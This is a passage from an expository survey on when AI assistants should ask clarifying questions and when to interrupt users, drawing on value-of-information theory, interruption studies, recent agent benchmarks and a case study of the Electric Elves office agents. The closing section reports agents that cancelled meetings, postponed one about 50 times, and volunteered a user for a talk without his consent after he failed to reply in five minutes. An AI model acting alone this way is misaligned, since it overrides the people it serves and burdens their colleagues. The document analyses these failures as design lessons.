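| Wanted or not, p = 0.5 | 50% | 1 bit | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Private entry, p = 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.08 | 0.155 | −0.075 |
| Entry and acceptance, p = 0.9 | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.28 | 0.155 | 0.125 |

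The assistant should ask only in the second and fourth situations, but no confidence cut-off produces that result. The assistant is equally confident about the private entry and the client's acceptance, so it would ask about both with a cut-off of 95 percent and about neither with a cut-off of 85 percent. Ranking the questions by information gain would put the project first because that answer removes the most uncertainty, even though it is the only answer that can't affect what the assistant does.

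Information gain is a better measure if it counts only uncertainty about something that matters, here whether the person wants the service. This helps with the project question, but entropy still ignores the stakes. Suppose an unwanted action does harm of 0.9 and a wanted one brings a benefit of 0.1, so that the threshold for acting is 0.9. At p = 0.5 the assistant would safely do nothing without an answer, and a reliable answer is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At p = 0.9 it is worth 0.09. The answer is nearly twice as valuable at 0.9, although it removes less than half as much uncertainty, because the assistant is then on the verge of doing something risky.

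Chen and Waggoner show that information gain equals the value of information for an agent whose only job is to state probabilities and whose score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Some systems have a similar purpose. Krause and Guestrin's main example is a network of temperature sensors in a building, where the aim is to know the temperatures and each reading uses battery power. Information gain suits a calendar assistant less well, because the assistant's job is to get the calendar right.

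Confidence cut-offs are also better than the table suggests. With fixed ratings and a single kind of question, the best policy is a pair of cut-offs, such as 0.27 and 0.80 in the first example. The problem comes when a designer reuses a cut-off for decisions with different stakes. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies the net-value rule to language-model agents, calls hand-tuned cut-offs "brittle" across domains and cost structures. It is just as critical of agents that ask a fixed number of questions whatever the task.

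Both simpler rules have the advantage of needing only probabilities. Net value of information also needs utilities, which are hard to get from users. When a designer knows almost nothing about the stakes, a cautious cut-off may be the best option available. But a rough judgment is often enough. A designer doesn't need exact ratings to see that the project's name makes no difference to the calendar entry, or that an email to a client is riskier than a private note. *A framework for soliciting clarification from users during plan recognition* (Cohen, Schmidt and van Beek, 1994) uses a criterion of this kind for programs that give advice. A program that cannot tell which plan a user has in mind should ask only when the difference matters to its response.

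### Clarification in early spoken dialogue

*A Computational Architecture for Conversation*, by Horvitz and his Microsoft colleague Tim Paek, applies these ideas to conversation. It describes the Bayesian Receptionist, a prototype for the front desk of a building on the Microsoft campus. The system inferred what visitors wanted from their words and from visual cues, using a hierarchy of models that ran from general goals to detailed ones. It used value of information to select its questions, and expected utility to determine when to move to a more detailed level and when to back up.

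Their next system, DeepListener, was designed to handle speech recognition errors, which were common at the time, particularly with a laptop's built-in microphone in a noisy room. *Harnessing Models of Users' Goals to Mediate Clarification Dialog in Spoken Language* (Horvitz and Paek, 2001) used LookOut's spoken offers of help as the test case. After each sound, DeepListener updated its probabilities for what the user meant and chose among five actions: perform the service, ask the user to repeat, mention a noise and ask about it, try to get the user's attention, or confirm that the user wanted to skip the offer. The developers rated each action in each of five situations, which gave 25 utilities.

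In one session, the user sat about four feet from the microphone, with fans running, and said "ummm" and then "okay". DeepListener recognized the reply with low confidence and asked for clarification. The user said "yes", which it also recognized with low confidence, and this time it performed the service. Neither reply alone would have justified acting, but together they made it likely enough that the user wanted the service. A system that considered each reply separately might have kept asking.

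DeepListener's ratings for asking the user to repeat already included the benefits and drawbacks of a question, like the asking line in the threshold model, and it did not calculate a separate value for each answer. Unlike Horvitz's 1999 model, it also kept an estimate of the user's frustration, which grew with each explicit turn. When the conversation was not making progress, DeepListener stopped to explain what it had heard and suggest, for instance, adjusting the microphone. Horvitz and Paek illustrate this with sample sessions, which show that the method runs and behaves sensibly. They had not yet measured how much it helps, as they were still preparing tests against an ordinary speech interface.

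### Questions that are only worth asking together

Apart from its frustration estimate, DeepListener chose only the best next step. Judging questions one at a time like this can make useful ones look worthless. Suppose an assistant has to set up a meeting between two colleagues, each equally likely to be in London or Paris that day, independently of the other. It should book a room if they are in the same city and a video call otherwise. The right format scores 1 and the wrong one 0, so a guess is worth 0.5. Learning where one colleague will be doesn't help, because the other is still equally likely to be in either city. Each question alone is therefore worth zero, but the two answers together raise the chance of choosing the right format from 0.5 to 1.

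If each question carries a penalty of 0.1, an assistant that looks only one step ahead calculates a net value of −0.1 for either question, so it guesses. Asking both would have gained 0.5, minus a total penalty of 0.2. Choosing questions by their information gain about the right format fails in the same way, because the first answer removes none of the uncertainty about the format.

Chen and Waggoner use this structure, with two random bits in place of the colleagues, as their basic example of complements, pieces of information that are worth more together. Temperature and dew point are a natural example for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, because rain is likely when the two are close. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are more like substitutes, since each is worth less once you have the other.

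The same failure can occur when every piece of evidence points in the same direction. Suppose the assistant starts at p = 0.2 and can look for hints that are twice as likely to appear if the person wants an appointment. One hint raises p to 0.33, two to 0.50 and three to 0.67, so it takes three to cross the threshold of 0.53. Checking for only one or two hints is therefore worthless, even if checking for three would be worth the trouble.

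Heckerman and colleagues describe the usual one-step procedure as inconsistent with its own assumptions, because it rates each test as if the doctor will act immediately after seeing the result, then considers another test. They propose an improvement that takes little computation. If no single test is worth its cost, they rank the tests by net value and evaluate the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any group is worth its combined cost, the doctor does the first test and the procedure starts again. To evaluate large groups quickly, they add up the weight of evidence from each test and approximate the total with a bell curve. In its basic form, this shortcut assumes that the tests are independent once the true diagnosis is known. It would detect the value of three weak hints, but for the two colleagues it would add zero to zero, so dependent evidence has to be entered as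 a cluster.

Full lookahead means planning for every answer to every possible sequence of questions. With ten yes-or-no questions, each can be unasked, answered yes or answered no, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states of knowledge to evaluate. With twenty questions there are about 3.5 billion. Looking just two questions ahead takes much less computation and would solve the problem of the two colleagues, but it would fail on a task that depends on three such facts.

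Better algorithms remove the difficulty only in special cases. Krause and Guestrin found efficient exact methods for variables that form a chain, such as hourly temperatures, where each reading depends directly only on its neighbors. They also proved that computing the value of a set of observations is #P-complete, as hard as the hardest counting problems, even in one of the simplest models of evidence, where the observations are independent of each other once the hidden fact is known. Finding the best set can be harder still.

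How close a practical method can get to the best choice of questions depends on how the questions interact. If each further answer adds less than the one before, approximate methods come close to guaranteeing 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best achievable value. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves this for information gain. It also shows that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently intractable problems is in fact easy. Chen and Waggoner prove a similar guarantee for substitutes in general. They also show that for complements, where answers are worth more together, no method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value without an exponential number of evaluations.

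Looking one step ahead often does reasonably well. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which one-step analysis did not significantly reduce accuracy. In Krause and Guestrin's temperature data, optimal selection reduced uncertainty by several percent more than the one-step method when readings were scarce, and the two methods picked almost the same readings when they were plentiful. The gap was larger when the task was to locate regions of DNA by asking an expert about individual positions. With six questions, the optimal method made 25 percent fewer classification errors than the one-step method. Recent conversational agents also use lookahead. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) describes one that keeps probabilities over what a user might want and rates each possible move by its long-term effect on the conversation.

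An assistant that talks to a person can choose what to ask, an option that a doctor ordering tests or a network of sensors may lack. The question "Will they both be in the same city on Thursday?" is worth 0.5 and requires one interruption.

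## When is the right moment to interrupt?

An assistant with a question worth asking still has to choose when to ask it. It can interrupt now, or wait until the person finishes a paragraph or puts down the phone. Waiting usually makes the question less disruptive, but in the meantime a colleague may give away a meeting slot, or the assistant may carry on with work that the answer would have changed. The loss that builds up while a decision stays unmade is called the wait cost.

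*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes how a program that tells people about new email can weigh the harm of interrupting them against the harm of delay. By the same rule, an assistant should interrupt with a question now only if that would do less harm than the delay and a later interruption combined.

Suppose an assistant has a question for someone who is writing, and interrupting now would cause a loss of 0.3. Asking at a natural break six minutes away would cause a loss of only 0.1, but each minute of delay adds 0.02. The total loss from waiting is 0.1 + 6 × 0.02 = 0.22, so the assistant should wait. If the break were more than ten minutes away, or if each minute of delay added more than about 0.033, it should interrupt at once.

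A program can't directly observe the cost of interrupting someone or of delaying a message, so Horvitz and his colleagues estimate both as averages. For the interruption, the program uses the calendar, the time of day, sounds in the office, and keyboard and mouse activity to infer how likely the person is to be doing various things, such as focused writing, browsing or having a casual conversation. If focused writing and browsing are equally likely, and an interruption costs 0.5 during writing and 0.1 during browsing, the expected cost is 0.3. For the delay, the program sorts messages into classes of urgency, each losing value at its own constant rate, and averages the rates, weighted by how likely the message is to belong to each class.

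People also eventually check their email without prompting, so an alert only saves the time until they would have looked. If a message loses 0.02 in value per minute and the person is likely to look in ten minutes anyway, an alert is worth 0.2, which doesn't justify the 0.3 lost by interrupting. The same reasoning applies to a question that an assistant leaves in a side panel for the person to find.

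The rule also gives a reason to save up questions. Three messages that are each worth 0.15 to hear about now would not justify three alerts at 0.3 each, but together they are worth 0.45, which justifies one slightly longer alert at 0.35. Horvitz and his colleagues warn that adding the values overstates the benefit when several messages concern the same matter.

The evaluation covered the program's estimates of urgency, but not whether its alerts came at better times. One author rated 200 messages by hand, and the program's estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with those ratings.

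### When nobody knows when the break will come

In the six-minute example, the assistant knew when the break would come. If it doesn't know, but delay loses value at a constant rate, the expected loss from waiting for the break depends only on the average wait. A break that is equally likely to come after 2 or 10 minutes gives the same 0.22 as before. If the two possibilities are 2 and 22 minutes, the average wait is 12 minutes and the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.34, which is worse than interrupting immediately.

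But the assistant can also wait two minutes and then ask, even if the break hasn't come. Half the time it asks at the break, for a total of 0.14, and half the time it interrupts the person's writing, for a total of 0.34. The average is 0.24, which is better than either alternative. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* studies policies of this kind, in which the program waits for the person to become free, but only up to a fixed limit.

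To find the limit, compare what another minute of waiting loses with what it might save. Let c be the extra cost of interrupting someone who is busy, here 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and let λ be the rate at which busy people become free. The assistant should keep waiting while

loss per minute < λ × c

If breaks come after six minutes on average and are equally likely at any moment, λ is 1/6 per minute and the right-hand side is about 0.033. With a loss of 0.02 per minute, the assistant should keep waiting, no matter how long it has already waited. If the loss rises to 0.05 per minute after ten minutes, for example because a colleague will start offering the slot to others, the assistant should ask at the ten-minute mark.

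The exception is when the loss eventually levels off, as it does once the meeting has taken place. The assistant then has to compare asking just before the loss rises steeply with waiting for a break, however long that takes. Waiting can be better if the total loss is small or if a break is likely to come before much of the loss builds up.

Achlioptas and Horvitz also collected data on how soon busy people become free. Over three working days, they logged 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees, whose own settings defined "busy" in terms of the program they were using and whether there was conversation in the office. The spells lasted 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. Messages are more likely to arrive during long spells than short ones, so the average wait for a message that arrives during a busy spell is about 53 seconds by these figures. Still, holding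 messages for at most a minute or two would avoid most interruptions of busy people with little delay.

But these spells are much shorter than the tasks people work on. Someone who switches from a document to a web browser for a moment may count as free while still holding a half-written argument in mind. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites estimates that programmers need 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. A program that looks only for a pause in typing could fail to account for most of that recovery time.

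### LookOut's estimate of when people are ready

For LookOut, the email and calendar program, the relevant break came when the user had finished reading. Horvitz had the program record how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling service themselves. This dwell time followed an S-shaped curve, staying nearly flat for short messages, rising steeply for medium ones and leveling off for long ones. Horvitz's plot for one user covers messages of up to 2,500 bytes, or roughly 400 words, and dwell times of up to ten seconds.

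LookOut came with a default timing model based on these data, but it could also fit one to a user by observing their email habits. Users could instead set a fixed delay. Horvitz suggests two ways to use such a model. The program can make the ratings of the outcomes depend on time and message length, or it can decide as before whether to offer help and then hold the offer until the user is probably ready.

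The data come only from messages that led users to open the calendar. They show when people who wanted to schedule something were ready to do it, which may not be when an unneeded offer would be least annoying. Horvitz also expected other features of a message to matter, such as ambiguous or complicated dates.

### Experiments on interrupting people

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether people mind an interruption less between steps of a task. First, 25 people watched recordings of computer tasks and noted where one step ended and the next began. The researchers treated the points on which many viewers agreed as the best moments to interrupt, and moments in the middle of less clearly defined steps as the worst. Sixteen students then edited documents, summarized video clips and searched for publications. They worked either without interruption or with interruptions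 at random moments or at supposedly good or bad ones. Each interruption was a full-screen window with a paragraph of news, for which they had to give a suitable headline.

Annoyance was 56 percent higher, frustration 49 percent higher and time pressure 55 percent higher at the worst moments than at the best. The students also rated the program as 43 percent more respectful of their work when it chose the best moments. Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took.

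The comparison with random moments matters most for an assistant, since a program that ignores timing interrupts more or less at random, but the results are less clear. Annoyance was 43 percent higher at random moments than at the best ones, but the two differed significantly only in ratings of time pressure. The experimenter watched each student's screen and triggered the interruptions by hand, so the study provides little evidence about whether software could find the good moments.

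Interruptions may do harm without making work take longer. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager answering a dozen emails. In two of three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted every two minutes by telephone or instant message, with questions either about personnel matters or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

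People answered the emails faster when the supervisor interrupted them, taking about 20 minutes, not counting the interruptions, compared with nearly 23 minutes when they weren't interrupted. They wrote slightly shorter messages and made no more errors. But their average stress rating rose from 6.9 to more than 9 on a 20-point scale, and frustration rose from 4.7 to about 6.5. Mark and her colleagues suggest that people work faster to make up for the time they expect to lose. An assistant that measured the effect of its questions only by how long people took over their work would conclude that the questions help.

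Questions on the same topic as the work were about as disruptive as unrelated ones, so an assistant can't assume that a question will be less disruptive just because it concerns what the person is doing.

*Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010) reports longer task times and no effect on stress, the reverse of what Mark and her colleagues found. The evidence for waiting until a boundary between tasks is more consistent, and *Counting the Wait* (2026), a review of this literature, concludes that interruptions at such boundaries reliably disrupt people less. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that instant messages early in a search task were more likely than late ones to make people forget what they were looking for.

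Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, studied timing outside the laboratory. For five days, 15 professional programmers used an assistant that offered suggestions about code quality at three kinds of moment. They took up 52 percent of the 155 offers made after they had committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). Of the 39 offers made after they had rejected one of the assistant's edits, they took up 31 percent and dismissed 62 percent.

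These figures fit the idea of waiting for a boundary, but the offers differed in content as well as timing, and a programmer who has just rejected an edit may be tired of the assistant. The third kind of offer, made after the programmer had written an ambiguous request, is the closest to a clarifying question. Programmers took up 46 percent of those 35 offers, not much below the figure for finished work. People may mind a question less when they have just asked for something and are waiting for the result.

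Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of AI agents for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. They found that agent runs of a few minutes left them stuck. Ten said they often watched the agent work, and eleven said they switched to another task, which broke up their attention. Although the users were idle in a sense, they didn't want pop-ups that demanded a response.

Pu and her colleagues then built a side panel that showed decisions the agent had made without asking, and tested it with 16 people. The panel helped them notice things they had failed to specify, but it also increased their mental workload. Interrupting a person who is waiting for an agent may therefore be less disruptive, but still require mental effort.

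### When a late answer is worth less

So far, the loss from delay has come from messages going stale or other people waiting. Delay can also cause a loss during a long task, because the agent keeps working on its best guess and the answer may arrive after the work it should have guided. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose value this way.

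The 84 task variants, each missing a piece of information, came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas has short tasks that use software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work, and SWE-Bench Pro has repairs to real programs. The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), an input (where to find the data), a constraint (a rule to follow) or context.

The researchers then supplied the missing information in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." They sent it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the average number of steps the same model took with full instructions. For comparison, they also ran each task with full instructions from the start and without ever supplying the information. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results show how much an answer helps at each point, whether or not an agent would have asked for it. The experiment included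 more than 6,000 runs with four language models from late 2025.

Gulati and colleagues explain the expected loss with a simple bound. Let V(0) be the value of the information at the start, and let C(t) be the share of the work that already depends on the agent's guess by time t. Then the value at time t is at most

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

If knowing the goal from the start raises the chance of success by 0.40, and a quarter of the work already depends on a guess about the goal, the answer can add at most 0.30. The paper defines C(t) as a share of the steps taken so far. Taken literally, this definition would make an answer about the goal worthless as soon as the agent took a first step that depended on it, so C(t) makes more sense as a share of the whole task. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo its work, which is true of a sent email but not of a draft. The researchers did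 not measure C(t), so the bound is an untested explanation of their results.

The table gives some of the main results. Each model tried each task three times, and the score is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing information | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
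| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On MCP-Atlas, an answer about the goal helped almost as much 10 percent of the way through a task as at the start, and didn't help at all by 70 percent. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for spreadsheets. Without clarification, the models produced JSON, a format meant for programs. Models that learned at 10 percent that the user wanted CSV used it from the start. At 50 percent, two of three models had to throw away three to five steps, and at 90 percent all of them had already finished in the wrong format.

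Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps its value for longer, up to about the middle of the task, because agents can find some of it by exploring. The MCP-Atlas figures only weakly support this. Full instructions raised the score by 0.24, but an answer 30 or 50 percent of the way through the task raised it by only 0.03, so most of the benefit was gone by then, as it was for goals.

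The kind of task seems to matter at least as much as the kind of information. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer about the goal still raised the score from 0.46 to 0.71 when it came 90 percent of the way through the task. Agents can often revise code they have already written, while a short sequence of tool calls may leave nothing to build on. On TheAgentCompany, the tasks were so hard that even full instructions brought the score only to 0.20, and supplying the goal partway through never helped.

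The paper's results contradict the abstract's stronger claim that an answer of any type after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, the score was 0.68 when a constraint was supplied 90 percent of the way through the task and 0.56 when it was never supplied. Late answers about goals and inputs also beat no answer. The claim fits a few cases, such as inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the score was 0.25 with an answer at 90 percent and 0.33 with none.

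Differences of that size may be noise. The MCP-Atlas goal results come from only 18 model-task pairs, so a single pair moves the score by almost 0.06, which is the entire difference between the scores at 30 and 50 percent. The context results on that benchmark come from five pairs. The early drop for goals, from 0.78 to 0.50, is large enough to take more seriously, but it comes from the same 18 pairs.

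If we treat the scores as probabilities of success, we can use them in the alerting rule with the costs from the first example, 0.3 for a question now and 0.1 for one at a natural break. Suppose the agent is 10 percent of the way through its task and the person's next break will come at 30 percent. For a missing goal on MCP-Atlas, asking now gives 0.78 − 0.3 = 0.48, while waiting gives 0.50 − 0.1 = 0.40, which is no better than never asking. On SWE-Bench Pro, asking now gives 0.86 − 0.3 = 0.56 and waiting gives 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71. The agent should therefore interrupt on MCP-Atlas and wait on SWE-Bench Pro, even though the person is equally busy in both cases.

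### When agents choose the moment themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran three of the models on tasks from TheAgentCompany, for 100 sessions each, and let them ask questions at any point. The prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told the models to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

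The researchers describe GPT-5.2 as over-asking, which is an odd label when every task was missing something. They also say the questions came too late to clarify goals, but the evidence for an early deadline comes mostly from MCP-Atlas. In the experiment, supplying the goal early brought no benefit on the office tasks used in these sessions, so the results can't show that the delay did any harm. GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as often as Claude but succeeded in 3 percent of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11 percent. Claude may have asked better questions, but other differences between the models might also explain the gap.

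*SWE-Clar* (2026) compares agents that ask all their questions before coding with agents that can switch between asking and coding, on programs written from scratch for a client. Two models each tried 100 tasks both ways. For one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when it asked first and 7 only when it could switch. For the other, the figures were 29 and 3. The models also got more of the client's requirements right when they asked first, so part of the advantage may come from better questions rather than from getting answers earlier.

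The value of a late answer also depends on how well the agent can repair its work. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on websites by changing the user's instructions 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of the way through a task. Large models such as Claude Opus 4.5 did best when the change came late, since they could reuse what they had already done. Smaller models did best when it came early, and had more trouble correcting their earlier steps as the task went on. Changed instructions differ from missing ones, but both leave the agent with work based on a wrong assumption.

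An early question can also be unnecessary, because the agent might have found the answer in the next file it opened. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyzes an agent that can either search for a missing requirement or ask about it. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed, and takes time the agent could have spent on other parts of the project. If those parts don't depend on the answer, the agent can ask early and work on them until the person replies, so it loses less time waiting.

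## What went wrong with the Electric Elves office agents?

An agent that manages a person's meetings usually can't make up for that person's slow reply by working on something else, because other people are waiting for the same answer. A research group at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute ran into this problem in 2000, when its members let a team of software agents, the Electric Elves, coordinate their working days.

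Each member had an agent called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant. The agents ran around the clock from June 2000, usually five to ten at a time. The fullest account of how the agents decided when to ask is *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, which Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe, three members of the group, first published in 2002.

### What the agents did

*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes how Friday tracked its user by combining their calendar, activity on their computer, infrared signals inside the building and, outdoors, a GPS receiver attached to a Palm VII handheld computer. If the user was missing from a meeting or too far away to get there in time, Friday sent a message to their phone or handheld asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let the others go ahead. It then passed the answer to the other attendees'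 Fridays, which told their users.

USC Viterbi's news story *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) gives an example of the system working well. Tambe had gone to the airport to pick up a visitor and got stuck in traffic. His Friday agent used GPS data to predict that he would be late, and the agents postponed his meeting without any action from him.

The agents also chose speakers for the group's research meetings by auction. Each bid indicated whether a person was capable of giving the talk and willing to do it, and Friday could bid for its user. The group didn't need a bid from everyone, and one auction ended after four of the nine members had bid. Another went to someone whose bid was "willing" but not "capable".

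Friday picked out lunches that other people had rated highly and faxed the orders to a nearby restaurant, but it still left the decision to order to its user. It faxed so many orders that the owner of a local Subway talked about having to market to computers. Meetings and talks were the hard cases, where Friday sometimes acted alone.

### Why a meeting makes asking hard

Ignoring an offer from LookOut did little harm, but a user who doesn't answer Friday holds up the whole group, because a meeting only works if everyone is there at the same time. If Friday waits for a reply, the other attendees sit in the meeting room. If it postpones the meeting, it disrupts the plans of people who came on time. If it wrongly tells them that its user isn't coming, they may start without someone they need.

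The user can usually judge better than Friday whether they will make it to a meeting, since GPS data can show where a person is but not what they intend to do. But Friday most needs to ask when the user is missing from the meeting room, and by then the user may be driving or talking to someone else. According to the researchers, users took about five minutes on average to answer a dialog box at their workstation, but about an hour to answer a message on the handheld.

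Asking earlier only partly solves the problem. An hour before the meeting, the user may be at their desk and quick to reply, but may not yet know whether they will be late. As the meeting approaches, users can judge this better but become harder to reach.

In Horvitz's model, a question burdens the person who is asked, but in Electric Elves it mostly burdens the colleagues waiting for the answer. Answering takes the user a few seconds, but if six colleagues wait ten minutes for the answer, they lose an hour of work between them. A Friday that considered only its own user's convenience would ask far too often.

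### The first method: two decision trees

The group based its first method on CAP, an earlier program that learned a user's scheduling preferences and gave advice about meetings. Like CAP, Friday used decision trees, which sort cases into categories through nested questions. For example, a tree might check whether the user is in the building, then how many minutes remain before the meeting, and end in the recommendation "delay by 15 minutes". The researchers built the trees from past examples with C4.5, a standard algorithm that picks the questions that best separate cases with different outcomes.

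Friday learned in four steps:

1. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do.
2. It also asked whether the user wanted it to make such decisions alone in the future.
3. From the answers to the first question, it learned a tree for choosing the action.
4. From the answers to the second, it learned a tree for choosing whether to act alone or hand the decision to the user.

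For each new decision, Friday consulted the second tree. If the result was to act alone, Friday took the action that the first tree recommended. Otherwise it asked the user and waited for a reply.

Early tests were promising, but Friday had no limit on how long it would wait for its user to reply. Meanwhile, the other attendees sat in the meeting room waiting for Friday to tell them whether the user was coming. If the user never replied, Friday never told them anything, and they had wasted their time.

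The group then had Friday do whatever the first tree recommended if the user didn't reply within five minutes. This helped, but it defeated the purpose of the second tree, which identified the decisions that users didn't want Friday to make alone. Friday was probably also worst at these decisions, since users had good reason to keep the difficult ones for themselves.

The average reply times can be used to estimate how often a Friday would decide alone. Suppose, as the researchers do, that a user who hasn't yet replied is equally likely to do so at any moment. If the average wait is five minutes, about 63 percent of users will reply within the five-minute limit. If the average is an hour, only about 8 percent will. So when users were away from their desks, a Friday that asked for a decision would make it alone more than nine times out of ten.

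### Four failures

Running day and night, the system with the five-minute limit made mistakes that the researchers call "dramatic failures". They list four.

In the first failure, Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the director of his division. The researchers say it had over-generalized from its training examples, which they don't describe. As a hypothetical example, suppose Tambe was away from the department shortly before three meetings, each with a student, and chose to cancel all three. "Cancel if the user is away" fits all three examples, so the algorithm could adopt it as a rule and apply it to the meeting with the director.

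Three examples out of three are weak evidence. A common estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case in favor and one against, which gives a probability of (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.8 that Tambe would want to cancel the next time. If a wrong cancellation does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, Friday should cancel only when the probability is above 0.9, so it should not cancel here. Even 0.8 is too high, because the estimate assumes that the director is just like the students.

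Friday couldn't make this comparison because its trees recorded which action the user chose, but not how bad the other actions would have been. The trees represented cancelling a chat with a student and cancelling a meeting with the director as the same action. A wrong recommendation does much less damage in a program that only gives advice, as CAP did, because the user can ignore it.

In the second failure, Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out and it had to choose an action. A short postponement would have been much safer. It would have annoyed the other attendees a little, but it would have given Pynadath more time to answer, and the meeting could still have taken place.

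A fixed limit also doesn't account for what is happening while Friday waits. Five minutes is a long time to wait if everyone is already sitting in the room, but if the meeting is an hour away, Friday has no reason to stop waiting so soon.

In the third failure, a Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total delay of about four hours. The agent was applying its rule correctly. Presumably the situation was much the same every five minutes, so the tree kept giving the same recommendation. The method did not account for the nuisance to the other attendees.

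Counting that nuisance would not necessarily have prevented the mistake. Suppose announcing a delay does 0.1 units of harm in total by bothering the other attendees, while leaving them to sit in the room for five minutes does 0.2. If Friday compares only the next five minutes, it will postpone every time. But 50 announcements add up to 5 units, and cancelling the meeting at the start might have done only 1. To avoid the mistake, Friday would also have had to foresee that it would probably face the same choice again. One long postponement would have been better than dozens of short ones, especially since each further delay tends to annoy people more than the last.

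The fourth failure combined two of these problems. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he was unwilling to give. It had again learned a wrong rule from a few examples. It asked him first, but followed the rule when he didn't answer in time.

The five-minute limit made little sense for this decision. The researchers estimate that users took about two days on average to decide whether to present. Under the same assumption about reply times as before, the chance of an answer within five minutes is about 1 in 600, so asking was almost pointless. There was also no hurry, because bids could come in over several days and the group could choose a speaker without hearing from everyone. The researchers suggest that Friday could have postponed the meeting to give Tambe more time. It could also have left his bid open.

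These four anecdotes come from the people who built the system and then designed its replacement. These people don't report how many decisions the trees made before the group abandoned them, so the failure rate can't be calculated. For 2000, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, while Chalupsky and colleagues give a total of 1,128, but neither total separates the early method from the later one. The failures are still informative because they follow directly from how the method worked. A rule that ignores its own earlier postponements can repeat them indefinitely, even if it rarely does.

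A simple rule forbidding Friday to cancel a meeting without its user's consent would have prevented the first two failures. But Friday would still have needed another option when the user didn't reply, and waiting forever had already failed. A cap on the number of postponements has the same problem, since Friday must still decide what to do after the last one.

### Where learned rules can work

The researchers write that, in theory, Friday might eventually have learned decision-tree rules for when to ask that balanced all the costs and handled the special cases, but that this would have taken a very large amount of training data.

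Even if each of the dozen recorded facts had only two possible values, there would be 4,096 possible situations. A tree doesn't need an example of each one, but it does need examples of those that call for an exception. Meetings with the division director are presumably rare, so examples that would prevent the most serious mistakes would be the slowest to accumulate. Friday also had to ask its user two questions to get each example, and one reason for having an agent was to spare users such interruptions.

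The researchers' main qualification is that learned rules can do well where conditions change little from one decision to the next. These conditions are how quickly the person is likely to reply, how much harm a delay does, and how much better the person's decision would be than the agent's. If they stay roughly the same, one way of handling every decision may be good enough, and a decision tree might learn it from a few examples.

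The Electric Elves had to handle users who could be at a desk or on a freeway, and meetings that ranged from informal chats to gatherings of the whole group. The researchers estimated that waiting five minutes and then acting is a good plan when Friday's judgment is about as good as the user's, but a very bad one when the user's judgment is ten times better, as it might be for an important meeting.

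This qualification is plausible, but the group didn't test it by running the trees somewhere with steadier conditions. The designer would also still have to notice when conditions had changed, because a tree that has worked for months on routine meetings will give a recommendation for an unusual one without any warning that the case is new.

### Privacy and social norms

The project began as a study of how software agents coordinate with each other. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reports that it also raised research issues the team hadn't anticipated, including privacy, the social norms of an office and adjustable autonomy.

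The privacy problem came from the same data that made the agents useful. Friday needed its user's location to predict a late arrival, but it also posted that location on a web page. Group members often used the page to find each other, but they felt they had less privacy because the page was always up to date and their own agents were monitoring them. Ordering lunch raised a separate concern because the agents needed private information such as credit card numbers.

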